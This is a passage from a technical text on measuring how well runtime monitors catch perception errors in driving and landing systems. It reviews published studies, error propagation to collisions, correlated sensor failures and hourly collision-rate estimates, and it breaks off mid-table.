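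The distinction also matters when developers build a monitor. A CIFAR-10 network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a few such outliers can stretch the ranges that Outside-the-Box treats as normal. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the monitor's average catch rate over the 54 combinations from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of alarms that were justified. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose alarm thresholds, also judges monitors by the errors they reject and notes that training sets often contain misclassified images.

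### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Three measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, describe what a monitor does for the whole machine. Let $S$ be a score for how safe the machine is after a given input, and $M$ a score for how well it carries out its task. The subscripts stand for the network alone ($f$), the network with its monitor ($f,m$) and perfect perception ($*$). Averaged over the operational distribution,

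$$\text{safety gain} = \mathbb{E}[S_{f,m} - S_f], \qquad \text{residual hazard} = \mathbb{E}[S_* - S_{f,m}],$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \mathbb{E}[M_f - M_{f,m}].$$

In the simplest version, $S$ is 0 for an error without an alarm and 1 otherwise, and $M$ is 0 for a correct output with an alarm and 1 otherwise. The three measures then reduce to counts divided by the number of inputs. Suppose that a network makes 200 errors in 10,000 frames, and that a monitor flags 140 of the errors and 490 correct frames:

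- The safety gain is 140/10,000 = 0.014.
- The residual hazard is 60/10,000 = 0.006.
- The availability cost is 490/10,000 = 0.049.

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the network's error rate, which is 0.02 here. Dividing the safety gain by that rate gives $d_f = 0.7$. If each frame counts as one demand, the residual hazard is the term $p_f(1-d_f)$ from the risk equation. Because 200 errors are a small sample, a tester who wanted the 0.9999 confidence used in the stop-sign calculation would have to use about 0.57 for $d_f$ instead of 0.7.

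A safety gain is hard to interpret without the availability cost, because even a monitor that raises alarms at random catches some errors. Flagging a random 30% of frames catches about 30% of the errors. The monitor in the example flags 6.3% of frames and catches 140 errors, while random flagging at that rate would catch about 13.

Some monitors fail this check. In one experiment, Guerin and colleagues built two monitors for a CIFAR-10 network and tested them on images with changed lighting. One monitor used the network's own features and had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. It therefore flagged 23% of the errors and 23% of the correct outputs, which is no better than chance. The other monitor used features from an autoencoder and flagged 57% of the errors and 45% of the correct outputs.

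### Weighting errors by the harm they can cause

The example so far counts all 200 errors equally. Suppose that 20 of them are missed pedestrians in the vehicle's path and the rest are harmless. The monitor that caught 140 errors caught only 8 of these 20, while a second monitor caught 100 errors, including 18 of the 20. The first monitor has the lower residual hazard if all errors count (0.006 against 0.010), but the second has the lower residual hazard if only the dangerous ones count (0.0002 against 0.0012).

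Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor on a simulated car that had to brake for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with twelve kinds of image disturbance, such as smoke, rain and sun flare. The monitor checked the image contrast and looked for bounding boxes that appeared too suddenly, and any alarm stopped the car at once.

| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
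|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors per frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and lost driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught 76% of detection errors but removed half of the hazard, measured by collisions. The second figure is based on about four collisions prevented out of eight, so the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 16% to 84%. The car also lost 80% of its driving time because a single false alarm ended the run, whereas the per-frame count treats a false alarm as affecting only one frame.

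In the drone experiment, false alarms could be dangerous. A drone that has lost its position looks for a landing zone without roads or buildings, and the monitor rechecks each candidate zone at full resolution. On 420 aerial images, the monitor removed 80.5% of the hazard when the researchers counted zones that the network had wrongly accepted, but only 34% when they judged the zone where the drone would actually land (a safety gain of 0.108 and a residual hazard of 0.212). Rejecting a safe zone may leave only worse ones, and if none remains, the drone comes down by parachute wherever it is. The bound on $R$ has no term for this risk because it counts every alarm as harmless.

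Each of these tests had only one monitor. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* compares five, for a car detector run on BDD100K images. Its proposed monitor learns fuzzy rules, which assign each image by degrees to typical conditions such as "clear, city street, daytime" and predict whether the detector is reliable in them. The inputs are annotations of weather, scene and time of day, plus measurements such as brightness and contrast. The researchers trained this monitor and three standard classifiers on about 6,100 images. The fifth monitor raised alarms at random. They first counted every missed object, then only missed cars in the region directly ahead. The table converts their results into catch rates and shares of images flagged.

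| Monitor | All misses caught | Images flagged | Hazardous misses caught | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51% | 44% | 40% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 39% | 39% | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 47% | 40% | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 7% | 8% | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 4% | 3% | 0% | 3% |

The neural network monitor rises from fourth place to first when only hazardous misses count, but the share of images it flags also rises, from 8% to 77%. Changing which errors count can't change how often a monitor raises an alarm, so the researchers must have retrained it or moved its threshold. The results are consistent with a total of only 13 hazardous misses, of which the neural network caught 11, and flagging 77% of images at random would have caught about 10. Naive Bayes and the decision tree also change places, with nearly constant alarm rates, but one caught five hazardous misses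 and the other caught three.

None of the monitors does much better than random flagging. (The published gains and residual hazards should also add up to the same total for every monitor, and when all misses count, the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47. The researchers probably divided by different numbers of images, which would not affect the catch rates.)

According to the paper's abstract, the fuzzy monitor increases safety more than the others, which is inconsistent with these numbers. The researchers attribute its low gain to having already excluded from the ODD the conditions in which the detector was unreliable, which left little to catch. But $R$ depends on the hazardous misses that remained, and the fuzzy monitor caught none of them, so the only value of $d_f$ this test supports is zero. The rules may still be useful for writing an ODD that people can read.

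### Distance and confidence find different things

In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) tested 16 scores, each based on a network's features or its confidence, on finding OOD images and on finding errors. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then used images with rulers or annotations as the OOD inputs. The table shows the results for one network design, averaged over five training runs.

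| Images and score | AUROC, OOD inputs | AUROC, errors |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, softmax confidence | 49.3% | 64.0% |
| Skin, Mahalanobis | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| Breast, softmax confidence | 55.8% | 66.3% |
| Breast, Mahalanobis | 77.1% | 52.7% |

The Mahalanobis score was far better than the other score at finding OOD images, but it was barely better than chance at finding errors on the breast images. On the skin images, the two scores were almost equally good at finding errors.

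To find out why confidence failed on OOD images, Anthony and Kamnitsas edited the ruler or annotation out of each of the 478 images and ran the network again. The marks sometimes made the network more confident, probably because they resembled patterns it had learned to associate with a diagnosis. Some of its answers were right only because of the mark, and rejecting low-confidence outputs increased the share of such answers among the remaining OOD images. A tester would count these answers as correct, but they could be wrong in a clinic that uses rulers differently.

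Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both scores, one after the other. This rejected more images, but the remaining predictions were more accurate and fewer of the remaining images were OOD. For a risk estimate, the tester should measure $d_f$ for the combination rather than add the two catch rates, because both scores may flag the same errors. Two monitors that each catch 50% of failures may together catch anywhere from 50% to 100%. Anthony and Kamnitsas's AUROCs can't supply $d_f$, because they don't refer to a single threshold.

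A distance score can detect errors well on roads like those in the training data but fail elsewhere. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, using three older segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes mostly from German cities. They computed a Mahalanobis distance for every pixel from the network's output values, with only correctly classified training pixels as the reference, and discarded pixels that were too far from it. Their trial requirement was to keep at least half of the pixels with an error of at most 15%, where error was 1 minus the overlap between predicted and true areas.

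| Test images | Pixels kept at 15% error, range over three networks |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation set | 98% to 99% |
| KITTI-360, validation set (Karlsruhe) | 46% to 93% |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 0.01% to 43% |
| BDD100K (United States) | 0.06% to 0.6% |

On Cityscapes, the error started at 18% to 20%, and the networks could meet the limit by discarding at most 2% of the pixels. On the American images, the error started at 43% to 53%, and the networks could meet the limit only by discarding nearly all the pixels. For some combinations of network and dataset, a stricter threshold even raised the error, because the filter removed a larger share of the correct pixels than of the wrong ones.

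Part of the decline comes from the data, because A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does and some BDD100K cameras point in other directions. The results are also optimistic, because Henriksson and colleagues varied the threshold separately within each image's range, which they say isn't feasible in operation. To get $d_f$ from such a test, one would fix a single threshold beforehand and count missed road users instead of pixels.

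### Monitors in series on a landing approach

Dario and colleagues evaluated their runway monitors by the network's errors, so their figures come closer to what the risk equation needs. Each monitor looks at something different:

- The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach, for example a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles along the track and a roll angle of at most 10°.
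- The OOD monitor measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in the image, and raises an alarm if any value is extreme compared with the training images.
- The third monitor applies the idea behind Outside-the-Box to values from just before the network's output. It uses only correct detections as its reference, as Guérin and colleagues recommend.

Dario and colleagues count only checks of the input as OOD monitoring. Most of the detectors in the two preceding sections would fall into their third category, because an unusual feature or low confidence may come from the image or from an error in how the network processes it.

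On the three measures, the results in the background section are a safety gain of 0.097, a residual hazard of 0.105 and an availability cost of 0.311. The series caught 48% of the failures, but it flagged 41% of all images, and random flagging at that rate would have caught 41% of the failures. The monitors were deliberately simple and the scoring rule was strict, so better components might well do better. Still, this series would give an aircraft little protection relative to the number of landings it would interrupt.

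The 48% is also not yet $d_f$. Some of the test images came from outside the ODD, and the tester would have to exclude these from the count. The position data were exact values from the image generator, whereas a real receiver has errors. The tester would also have to count successive images from one approach as a single demand. These changes require a different count and recordings from real flights, but no new method.

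*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses a similar name for a different condition. It calls an input out of model scope if the network's internal features lack the meaningful content on which its position estimate normally depends. The monitor would discard the estimate for such an input even if it were right. This is a sensible precaution, but the share of such inputs that the monitor detects isn't $d_f$ either. To measure $d_f$, the tester would have to count how many wrong position estimates the monitor discards.

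### Learning from the detector's own misses

Mahalanobis scores and Outside-the-Box flag inputs that deviate from a learned model of normal inputs. Developers can also train a monitor directly on examples of failure. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained such a monitor to predict one safety-related failure of the object detector YOLOv8, missing a person. They ran the detector on 64,115 photographs of everyday scenes and labelled each one "unsafe" if the detector missed at least one person.

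Their monitor compares the detector's internal features with a description of the same image from DINO, a large network that learned from unlabelled pictures. Additional layers turn each of the two into a vector $v$ of 64 numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s = \frac{v_{\text{detector}}\cdot v_{\text{DINO}}}{\lVert v_{\text{detector}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{DINO}}\rVert}$$

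Training pushes the vectors together for safe images and apart for unsafe ones. The score can therefore reveal a person for whom the detector produced no box, which confidence scores for individual boxes can't do. Two unrelated vectors with this many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so an image that neither network can interpret should also trigger an alarm.

On 2,693 test photographs, the person detector alone found 64.3% of the people. With the monitor's threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. The monitor separated safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 92.9%, while three OOD detectors using the person detector's features reached 52.5% to 54.3%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the OOD detectors had seen no examples of failure. A simpler classifier that used both networks' features and the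 same labels reached 83.7%, compared with the new monitor's 84.5%, so most of the advantage seems to come from the labels and the second network, and little from the angle.

Zimmermann and colleagues report a 56.6% reduction in missed persons, but this compares the miss rates before and after rejection. It is not the share of missed persons that the monitor caught, which also depends on how many people were in the rejected images. They don't report that number, but their figures give a limit. The accepted images can't contain more detected people than the whole test set, so they contain at most

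$$\frac{0.643}{0.845} \approx 76\%$$

of all people. Of these, 15.5% are missed, which is at most 11.8% of all people. Since the detector missed 35.7% in total, at least two-thirds of the missed people were in images that the monitor rejected. A catch rate of 0.67 or more at a false-alarm rate of 5% is much better than anything in the runway or fuzzy-rule tests, although the tasks differ.

The advantage shrinks when conditions change. With the threshold unchanged, the average share of people found in accepted images rose only from 29.1% to 34.2% across six sets of unusual images, such as cartoons, sketches and bad weather. In bad weather, the set most relevant to a car, it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, and the same calculation guarantees a catch rate of only 22%. On sketches, three of the OOD scores, including one based on DINO's features, did better than the new monitor (32.7% to 34.1%, against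 29.5%). The paper's conclusion states that the monitor achieves 85% on both familiar and new kinds of images, but its results table contradicts this.

This monitor is the best candidate in this section for a useful $d_f$, but the value would have to come from a new test. The test photographs don't represent any road, and a missed spectator in a stadium counts as much as a missed child in front of the car. A tester would run the monitor with a fixed threshold on recordings from the ODD, count only people in or near the vehicle's path, and treat each encounter as one demand. According to Ferreira and colleagues, such a test should also include every threat that the safety analysis has identified, since a monitor may catch errors from one cause and miss those from another. The developers would also have to measure the computing delay, because the car must run two large networks on each image.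 Since the monitor learns the failures of one particular detector, they would have to train and test it again whenever they retrain that detector.

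## How perception errors propagate to a collision

Zimmermann and colleagues tested their monitor on single photographs, but a car records a pedestrian in many successive frames. Several other programs also process each detection before the car brakes, and they compensate for many of the detector's errors but make others worse.

### From a missed frame to the brakes

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps into its lane 35 m ahead. The camera records 10 frames per second, and the detector misses the pedestrian in some of them.

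A tracker then links detections from successive frames into one track per object. Most trackers keep a track for several frames after the last detection and estimate where the object has moved, so a few missed detections do little harm if the car is already tracking the pedestrian. Misses are worse when the pedestrian has just appeared, because most trackers also require several detections before they accept a new object. This rule suppresses false detections but lengthens the delay before the car starts tracking the pedestrian.

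Sensor fusion combines the objects found by different sensors. It can recover a pedestrian that one sensor missed if the lidar detects the pedestrian, but it can also discard a correct detection. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which the radar detects an obstacle in front of the car and the camera misses it. If the fusion software prioritizes the camera, it treats the radar's detection as false, and the planner receives a list of objects without the obstacle.

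Prediction software then extrapolates each detected object's movement. A position error of 0.5 m stays at 0.5 m, but a velocity error of 1 m/s produces a position error of 3 m after three seconds. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the software predicts no path for them.

Most perception errors propagate no further than the planner because they don't change the path or speed it chooses for the car. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues point out in *PEM* (2023) that misclassifying an obstacle is not critical if the car stops for it or avoids it anyway. But near a decision threshold, the planner can amplify a small error. If a 20 cm error moves a pedestrian's predicted path just outside the lane, the car may keep going instead of braking.

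The brakes need about 16 m to stop the car from 50 km/h at a deceleration of 6 m/s². That leaves 19 m, which the car covers in 1.36 seconds. If the tracker, planner and brakes together take 0.36 seconds, the detector can miss the pedestrian for one second, or ten frames, and the car still stops in time. Each further missed frame makes the collision more severe. With a total delay of 1.5 seconds, the car hits the pedestrian at about 17 km/h, and with 2 seconds at about 37 km/h.

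### Covariance propagation

The oldest way to carry uncertainty along this chain is a formula for covariances. Let $x$ be an object's estimated state, such as its position and velocity, and let the matrix $\Sigma_x$ contain the variances and covariances of the errors in $x$. If the next step calculates $y = Ax + w$, where $w$ is additional independent noise with covariance $Q$, then

$$\Sigma_y = A\,\Sigma_x A^\top + Q.$$

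If the step is a nonlinear function of $x$, engineers replace $A$ with the function's derivatives at the estimated state. The result is an approximation, and it is poor if the function curves noticeably within the range of the uncertainty.

For a pedestrian who keeps a constant velocity, the variance of the position predicted $T$ seconds ahead is

$$\sigma^2(T) = \sigma_p^2 + 2T\sigma_{pv} + T^2\sigma_v^2,$$

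where $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_v$ are the standard deviations of position and velocity and $\sigma_{pv}$ is their covariance. With 0.2 m, 0.5 m/s and no covariance, the standard deviation after two seconds is 1.02 m, nearly all of it from the velocity. A Kalman filter, the standard tracking algorithm, applies this calculation in every frame and then reduces the uncertainty using the new measurement. Piazzoni and colleagues note that it assumes normally distributed noise and linear motion.

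The formula fails in situations that matter for safety:

- A missed pedestrian has no estimated state and therefore no covariance, so the most dangerous error never enters the calculation.
- A pedestrian at the kerb may step out or wait. The average of these two futures is a pedestrian halfway into the lane, which is neither.
- Suppose that the planner brakes only for objects within 10 m, and an object's estimated distance is 11 m with a standard deviation of 1 m. The braking command is constant around 11 m, so its derivative is zero and the formula gives no uncertainty about braking. With normally distributed errors, there is a 16% chance that the object is within 10 m.
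- A Kalman filter usually treats errors in successive frames as independent. If each position has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the average of ten independent ones has 0.16 m. With a correlation of 0.5 between every two frames, the right figure is 0.37 m.

Sampling can handle distinct futures and thresholds. The software draws many possible states from the estimated distribution, runs the prediction and the planner on each, and counts the collisions. This takes a lot of computing when collisions are rare, because the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{N\mu}$ for $N$ runs and a collision probability $\mu$. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) calculates that estimating a probability of one in a million to within 1% would take 10 billion runs.

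### Perception error models

Sampling also requires a distribution of errors that includes misses, which a perception error model provides. The model takes the true objects in a simulated scene and returns a list like the one a real perception system would produce, with some objects missing and others in the wrong place. The planner uses this list, so the simulator doesn't have to render camera images, which take a lot of computation and differ from real ones.

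*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) models misses with a two-state Markov chain. In each frame an object is either detected or missed, and the probability of each state in the next frame depends only on the current one. The chain is defined by the overall share of time the object is missed and the average time before the state changes, which the researchers varied up to 10 seconds. A detector with a 5% miss rate could miss an object in scattered single frames or for several seconds at a time, and standard detection scores do not capture the difference.

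For the 2023 study, Piazzoni and colleagues learned the model from data by running the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on the nuScenes recordings and comparing its output with the annotations. They divided the car's surroundings into cells 10 m deep and 30° wide, and split each cell by how much of the object was visible. For each combination of cell and visibility level, they estimated the probabilities of the Markov chain and the mean and spread of the position errors. Where a cell contained few objects, they adjusted its values towards those of the neighbouring cells.

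The researchers built one model for the front camera alone, one for lidar alone, and one for camera, lidar and radar together. Apollo's planner then drove a simulated car 500 times with each model in three scenarios. The table shows how often the car came within 1 m of the pedestrian or vehicle, which they consider as severe as a collision.

| Scenario | Camera | Lidar | All sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
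| Pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slow vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the pedestrian scenario, the camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two models, but its position errors were so large that the planner didn't recognise the impending collision. A developer who compared only detection rates would have missed the problem. The combined scenario was safer than the pedestrian scenario because the planner drove more slowly with two potential obstacles.

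Lidar had no close approaches in 500 runs, but its true rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. All these rates apply only to the scripted scenarios, in which the car always hits the pedestrian unless it reacts.

The researchers say the main limitation of their approach is that developers must define and model each type of error explicitly. Their model leaves out some errors. It never produces false detections, for example, and it draws a new random position error in every frame, whereas real errors often persist. It also assigns the same miss probability to all objects in the same cell with the same visibility, so it doesn't include pedestrians whom the detector would miss in every frame because of, say, dark clothing. The researchers acknowledge that proper validation would require tests with a physical car.

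### A crash probability from detection rates

Innes and Ramamoorthy used a perception error model to estimate the probability of a crash. Their detector was a version of YOLO trained on KITTI, a set of German traffic images. They trained a small neural network on the detector's results for 37,498 labelled objects to predict the probability of detection from an object's type, position, orientation and degree of occlusion.

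In the simulator CARLA, one car followed another at 70 km/h, 15 m behind, until the front car braked abruptly. The following car braked only if the model returned a detection and the front car was within 10 m. A distance below 2 m counted as a crash. There were no crashes in 10,000 ordinary runs.

The researchers therefore used importance sampling, which simulates a worse detector and corrects for the difference:

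$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{crash in run } i]\;\prod_t \frac{p_{i,t}}{q_{i,t}}$$

Here $p_{i,t}$ is the real detector's probability of the result in frame $t$ of run $i$, and $q_{i,t}$ is the worse detector's. If the real detector misses the car in front in 2% of frames and the worse one misses it in 50%, a crash after ten misses gets a weight of only $(0.02/0.5)^{10}$, or about 1 in 100 trillion.

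The estimated crash probability depended heavily on the choice of the worse detector. A detector that missed half of all frames regardless of distance caused 77 crashes in 100 runs and gave an estimate of $2.6\times10^{-48}$. Most of these crashes involved sequences of misses that the real detector would almost never produce. The proposed method adjusted the miss rate in ten stages, each time favouring the runs that had come closest to a crash. The resulting detector performed almost normally at safe distances and worse at short ones. It caused 52 crashes in 100 runs and gave an estimate of $5.0\times10^{-15}$, with a standard error of $3.8\times10^{-15}$.

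A real car is unlikely to be that safe in this situation. The calculation multiplies the probabilities for individual frames, so it assumes that misses are independent given the model's inputs, which don't include weather, lighting or the vehicle's colour. If the detector never recognised 1 in 10,000 front vehicles because of their appearance, the crash probability would be at least 0.0001, which is 20 billion times the estimate.

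### Ten misses in a row

Innes and Ramamoorthy give a more extreme example in their introduction. If a detector is 99% accurate and a crash requires it to miss an obstacle in 20 successive images, the probability of a crash is $0.01^{20} = 10^{-40}$. As with the stop sign missed in five successive images, this figure holds only if the misses are independent.

In the pedestrian example, the car has no time to spare after ten misses in a row. The next table gives the probability of ten consecutive misses for a detector that misses pedestrians in 5% of frames. For the Markov chain with an average gap of $L$ frames, this probability is $0.05\,(1-1/L)^9$.

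| How the misses occur | Probability of ten in a row |
|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 1 in 10 trillion |
| In gaps averaging 2 frames | 1 in 10,000 |
| In gaps averaging 10 frames | 1 in 52 |
| 0.1% of pedestrians missed in every frame, others independently | 1 in 1,000 |

A test on single frames would give the same miss rate in all four cases. In the last case, the pedestrians who are always missed account for only 2% of the missed frames, so a tester could easily overlook them. To show with 95% confidence that they make up at most 0.1% of all pedestrians, the tester would need recordings of 2,995 different pedestrians, each detected in time.

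### Sensors that fail together

The same problem arises with redundant sensors. Suppose that a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians for long enough to cause a collision. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian in 1 of 10,000 encounters. In general, the probability is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_A m_B + \text{Cov}(m_A, m_B),$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the average miss rates. The covariance measures how far the two miss rates rise and fall together as conditions change, provided that the failures are independent within each condition.

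Suppose that 2% of encounters occur in fog and that each sensor misses 30% of pedestrians there. To keep the average at 1%, each must miss about 0.41% in clear conditions. Both then miss

$$0.02\times0.3^2 + 0.98\times0.0041^2 \approx 0.0018$$

of all pedestrians, which is 18 times the figure for independent failures. Nearly all of this comes from the fog. A third sensor with the same miss rates would lower the probability to 0.00054, a reduction by a factor of 3.4 instead of the 100 that independence would give.

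Safety engineers often describe shared failures with a beta factor, the fraction of one channel's failures that also affect the other. In the fog example, the beta factor is 18%. Its value depends on which sensors the developers combine. Low sun can dazzle two cameras at once but hardly affects radar, so pairing a camera with radar protects better against glare than pairing two cameras.

Sensor failures may not be independent even within one kind of weather. Piazzoni and colleagues mention that dark surfaces degrade lidar, and a person in dark clothing at night is also hard for a camera to detect. Testers can't identify such overlaps from each sensor's separate miss rate, so they have to record the same encounters with all sensors and count how often the sensors fail together. Demonstrating a joint miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 encounters with no joint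 misses.

### Weighting an error by its effect on the plan

A missing car in the path of the planned turn can cause a collision, but a missing car on the far side of the junction may not matter at all. A monitor that stopped the car for both would cause many needless stops. Antonante and colleagues therefore compare how dangerous the current plan is in the scene as perceived and in the scene as it probably is:

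- A fault detector reports what has gone wrong, for example that the camera has missed an obstacle detected by the radar.
- A scene generator produces plausible corrected scenes, for example with the obstacle where the radar detected it.
- A prediction network generates possible movements of the other road users, and the software calculates 1,000 danger scores for the perceived scene and 1,000 for the corrected ones. The score may reflect the time to collision, for example.

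Let $A$ be the danger score in the perceived scene and $B$ the score in a corrected one. The relative scenario risk is

$$\text{RSR} = P(B > \theta \mid A \le \theta),$$

with the threshold $\theta$ at a high percentile of $A$. The monitor raises an alarm if the lower confidence bound on this probability exceeds 0.9.

Suppose $\theta$ is the 90th percentile and only 4% of the futures in the corrected scenes score below it. The software can't determine how $A$ and $B$ depend on each other, so it assumes the most favourable case, in which all these futures belong to the 90% with a low $A$. The RSR is then at least $1 - 0.04/0.9 = 0.956$. Allowing for sampling error lowers the bound to about 0.91, which still triggers an alarm.

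The researchers tested this on 100 simulated scenarios based on nuPlan, a collection of recorded drives, and inserted faults such as missing vehicles, ghost obstacles and wrong velocities. The car collided in 24 of them. They also tested a monitor based on the predicted collision probability and one that assumes that all road users steer towards a collision. These are the counts implied by their results:

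| Monitor | Alarms in 24 scenarios with a collision | Alarms in 76 scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Relative scenario risk | 22 | 5 |
| Collision probability | 22 | 57 |
| Worst-case behaviour | 23 | 71 |

The first alarm came an average of 4.7 seconds before the collision, with a median of 3.0 seconds. With only 24 collisions, the 95% confidence interval for the share missed is wide, from 1% to 27%.

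These results don't give a catch rate for the whole monitor. The researchers assumed that the fault detector had found and identified every fault, and they made the corrected scenes by adding slight noise to the true ones. If a real fault detector found 60% of the dangerous faults, the whole monitor would catch about 55%.

The statistical guarantee also has a gap. The best results came with $\theta$ at the 99th percentile. With 1,000 samples, the formula adds a safety margin of 3.9 percentage points, which pushes the percentile above 100, where none exists. If the formula were applied literally, the lower bound would be zero and the monitor would never raise an alarm. The software presumably used the highest sampled score instead, which the proof doesn't cover. About 15,000 samples would make the margin small enough, but the calculation already took 0.29 seconds on average with 1,000.

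The RSR measures how much more dangerous the scene is than it appeared, so an RSR of 0.95 can't be used in a risk estimate as a 95% chance of a collision. In offline tests, the tester can apply the same idea more simply, because they know the true scene and can run the planner once with the true objects and once with the perceived ones. Only errors that cause a collision in the second run but not the first count towards $p_f$.

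### Checking modules against each other

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) covers the fault detector that this method assumes. It uses a diagnostic graph whose nodes are the possible faults and the available cross-checks. A line connects each check to every fault that could make it fail. If the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the radar, while those two agree, the camera is most likely at fault.

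For Apollo's obstacle detection, the researchers compared every pair among camera, lidar, radar and the fused result. For each of the six pairs, they checked whether the number of obstacles differed in the area both covered, whether matched obstacles were at least 2.5 m apart, and whether their classes differed, for a total of 18 checks. Several algorithms then inferred the faults from which checks failed. A factor graph, which searches for the most probable combination of faults, performed best overall.

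The probability model they propose for a check is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \prod_i (1-d_i)^{f_i}(1-a_i)^{1-f_i},$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if fault $i$ is present and 0 otherwise, $d_i$ is the probability that the check detects the fault, and $a_i$ is the probability that it fails without one. If a check detects a fault in either sensor with a probability of 0.9, it should pass only 1% of the time when both are faulty. But if both sensors miss the same pedestrian, their object counts agree and the check passes. The model would then treat the agreement as strong evidence that both sensors are working. The researchers acknowledge that a check may pass when both sensors fail in the same way.

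They tested the method in the LGSVL simulator on ten difficult scenes, such as an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. The factor graph correctly classified 93.3% of possible faults as present or absent. (The paper's text gives 96.7% overall, but its table shows that this figure covers only the modules' outputs.) A simple rule that always attributes the fault to the sensor ranked less reliable reached 92.4%. The accuracies are high partly because most faults are absent most of the time. In one comparison, the factor graph found only 67% of the faults that were present.

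A risk estimate often only requires knowing that something is wrong. The factor graph was correct about this in 76.7% of cases, while a rule that raised an alarm whenever any check failed was correct in 89.1%. The factor graph sometimes classified a failed check as a false alarm. Locating the fault is more useful for repairing the system or choosing which sensor to ignore.

Another scene, with a deer, shows that cross-checks between sensors can give early warning but can fail when the sensors miss the same object. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.4 m/s and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view. The camera and the lidar both missed it, so their outputs agreed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again.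 In the fog example, 18% of the camera's misses would coincide with a lidar miss, and comparing the two sensors would catch none of these shared misses.

### From a frame-level error rate to harm per hour

The pedestrian example can now be converted into a rate. Let $\nu_s$ be the number of encounters of type $s$ per hour in which the car must react, $G$ the time for which the perception system fails to report the object, and $g_s$ the longest such delay that still avoids a collision. Without a monitor,

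$$\text{collisions per hour} = \sum_s \nu_s\, P(G > g_s \mid s).$$

Multiplying each term by the expected harm at the resulting impact speed gives the harm per hour. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out 35 m ahead once in 100 hours of driving, that the detector misses pedestrians in 5% of frames on average, and that ten successive misses lead to a collision. If misses are independent, the car would hit a pedestrian about once in $10^{15}$ hours. If the detector never detects 0.1% of pedestrians, the car would hit one about once in 100,000 hours, and if misses come in runs averaging ten frames, about once in 5,200 hours.

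To make this calculation for a real car, developers would have to measure:

- how often each type of encounter occurs per hour, with the speeds and distances involved
- how long each object goes unreported after it becomes visible, measured after tracking and fusion and with all sensors recording the same encounter
- how large the position and velocity errors are, and how long they persist
- how much delay and error the planner and brakes can tolerate, from simulation or a test track
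- how severe the injuries are at each impact speed
- how often false detections cause hard braking, which neither the 2023 Piazzoni model nor that of Innes and Ramamoorthy includes.

The distribution of gaps is probably the hardest to measure. At one emergency per 100 hours, recording the 2,995 pedestrians needed for the 0.1% bound would take about 300,000 hours of driving. Developers could record that many much sooner by including everyone who walks near the road, but they would then have to show that the detector is no more likely to miss a person who suddenly steps out from between parked cars than one walking nearby.

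## From alarm to safe state

A correct alarm lowers the risk only if it comes early enough and the fallback leads to a safe state. In the scene with the deer, the alarm came early enough for the car to stop. An alarm one second before the collision would have been just as correct, but the car would still have hit the deer.

### The time budget

After a dangerous condition begins, the software has to detect it, decide whether to react and, if a person is the fallback, issue an alert. The driver then has to notice the alert, understand the situation and brake. Let $D$ be the distance to an obstacle when the condition begins, $v$ the car's speed and $a$ its deceleration. The car stops in time if

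$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{alert}}+t_{\text{respond}} \le \frac{D}{v}-\frac{v}{2a}.$$

The right side is the time the car would take to reach the obstacle at constant speed, minus the time it would take to cover its braking distance at that speed.

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary vehicle. When the car is 200 m away, low sun dazzles the camera and the network stops detecting the vehicle. With a deceleration of 6 m/s², as in the pedestrian example, the right side is 7.2 − 2.3 = 4.9 seconds. Assume the software takes 1 second to detect the glare, 0.3 seconds to decide and 0.2 seconds to issue the alert, and the driver brakes 2.5 seconds later. These steps take 4 seconds, so the car stops 25 m before the vehicle. The table changes one or two of the assumptions at a time. In the last two rows, the car brakes by itself 0.5 seconds after detecting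 the glare.

| Time to detect the glare | Driver's response time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
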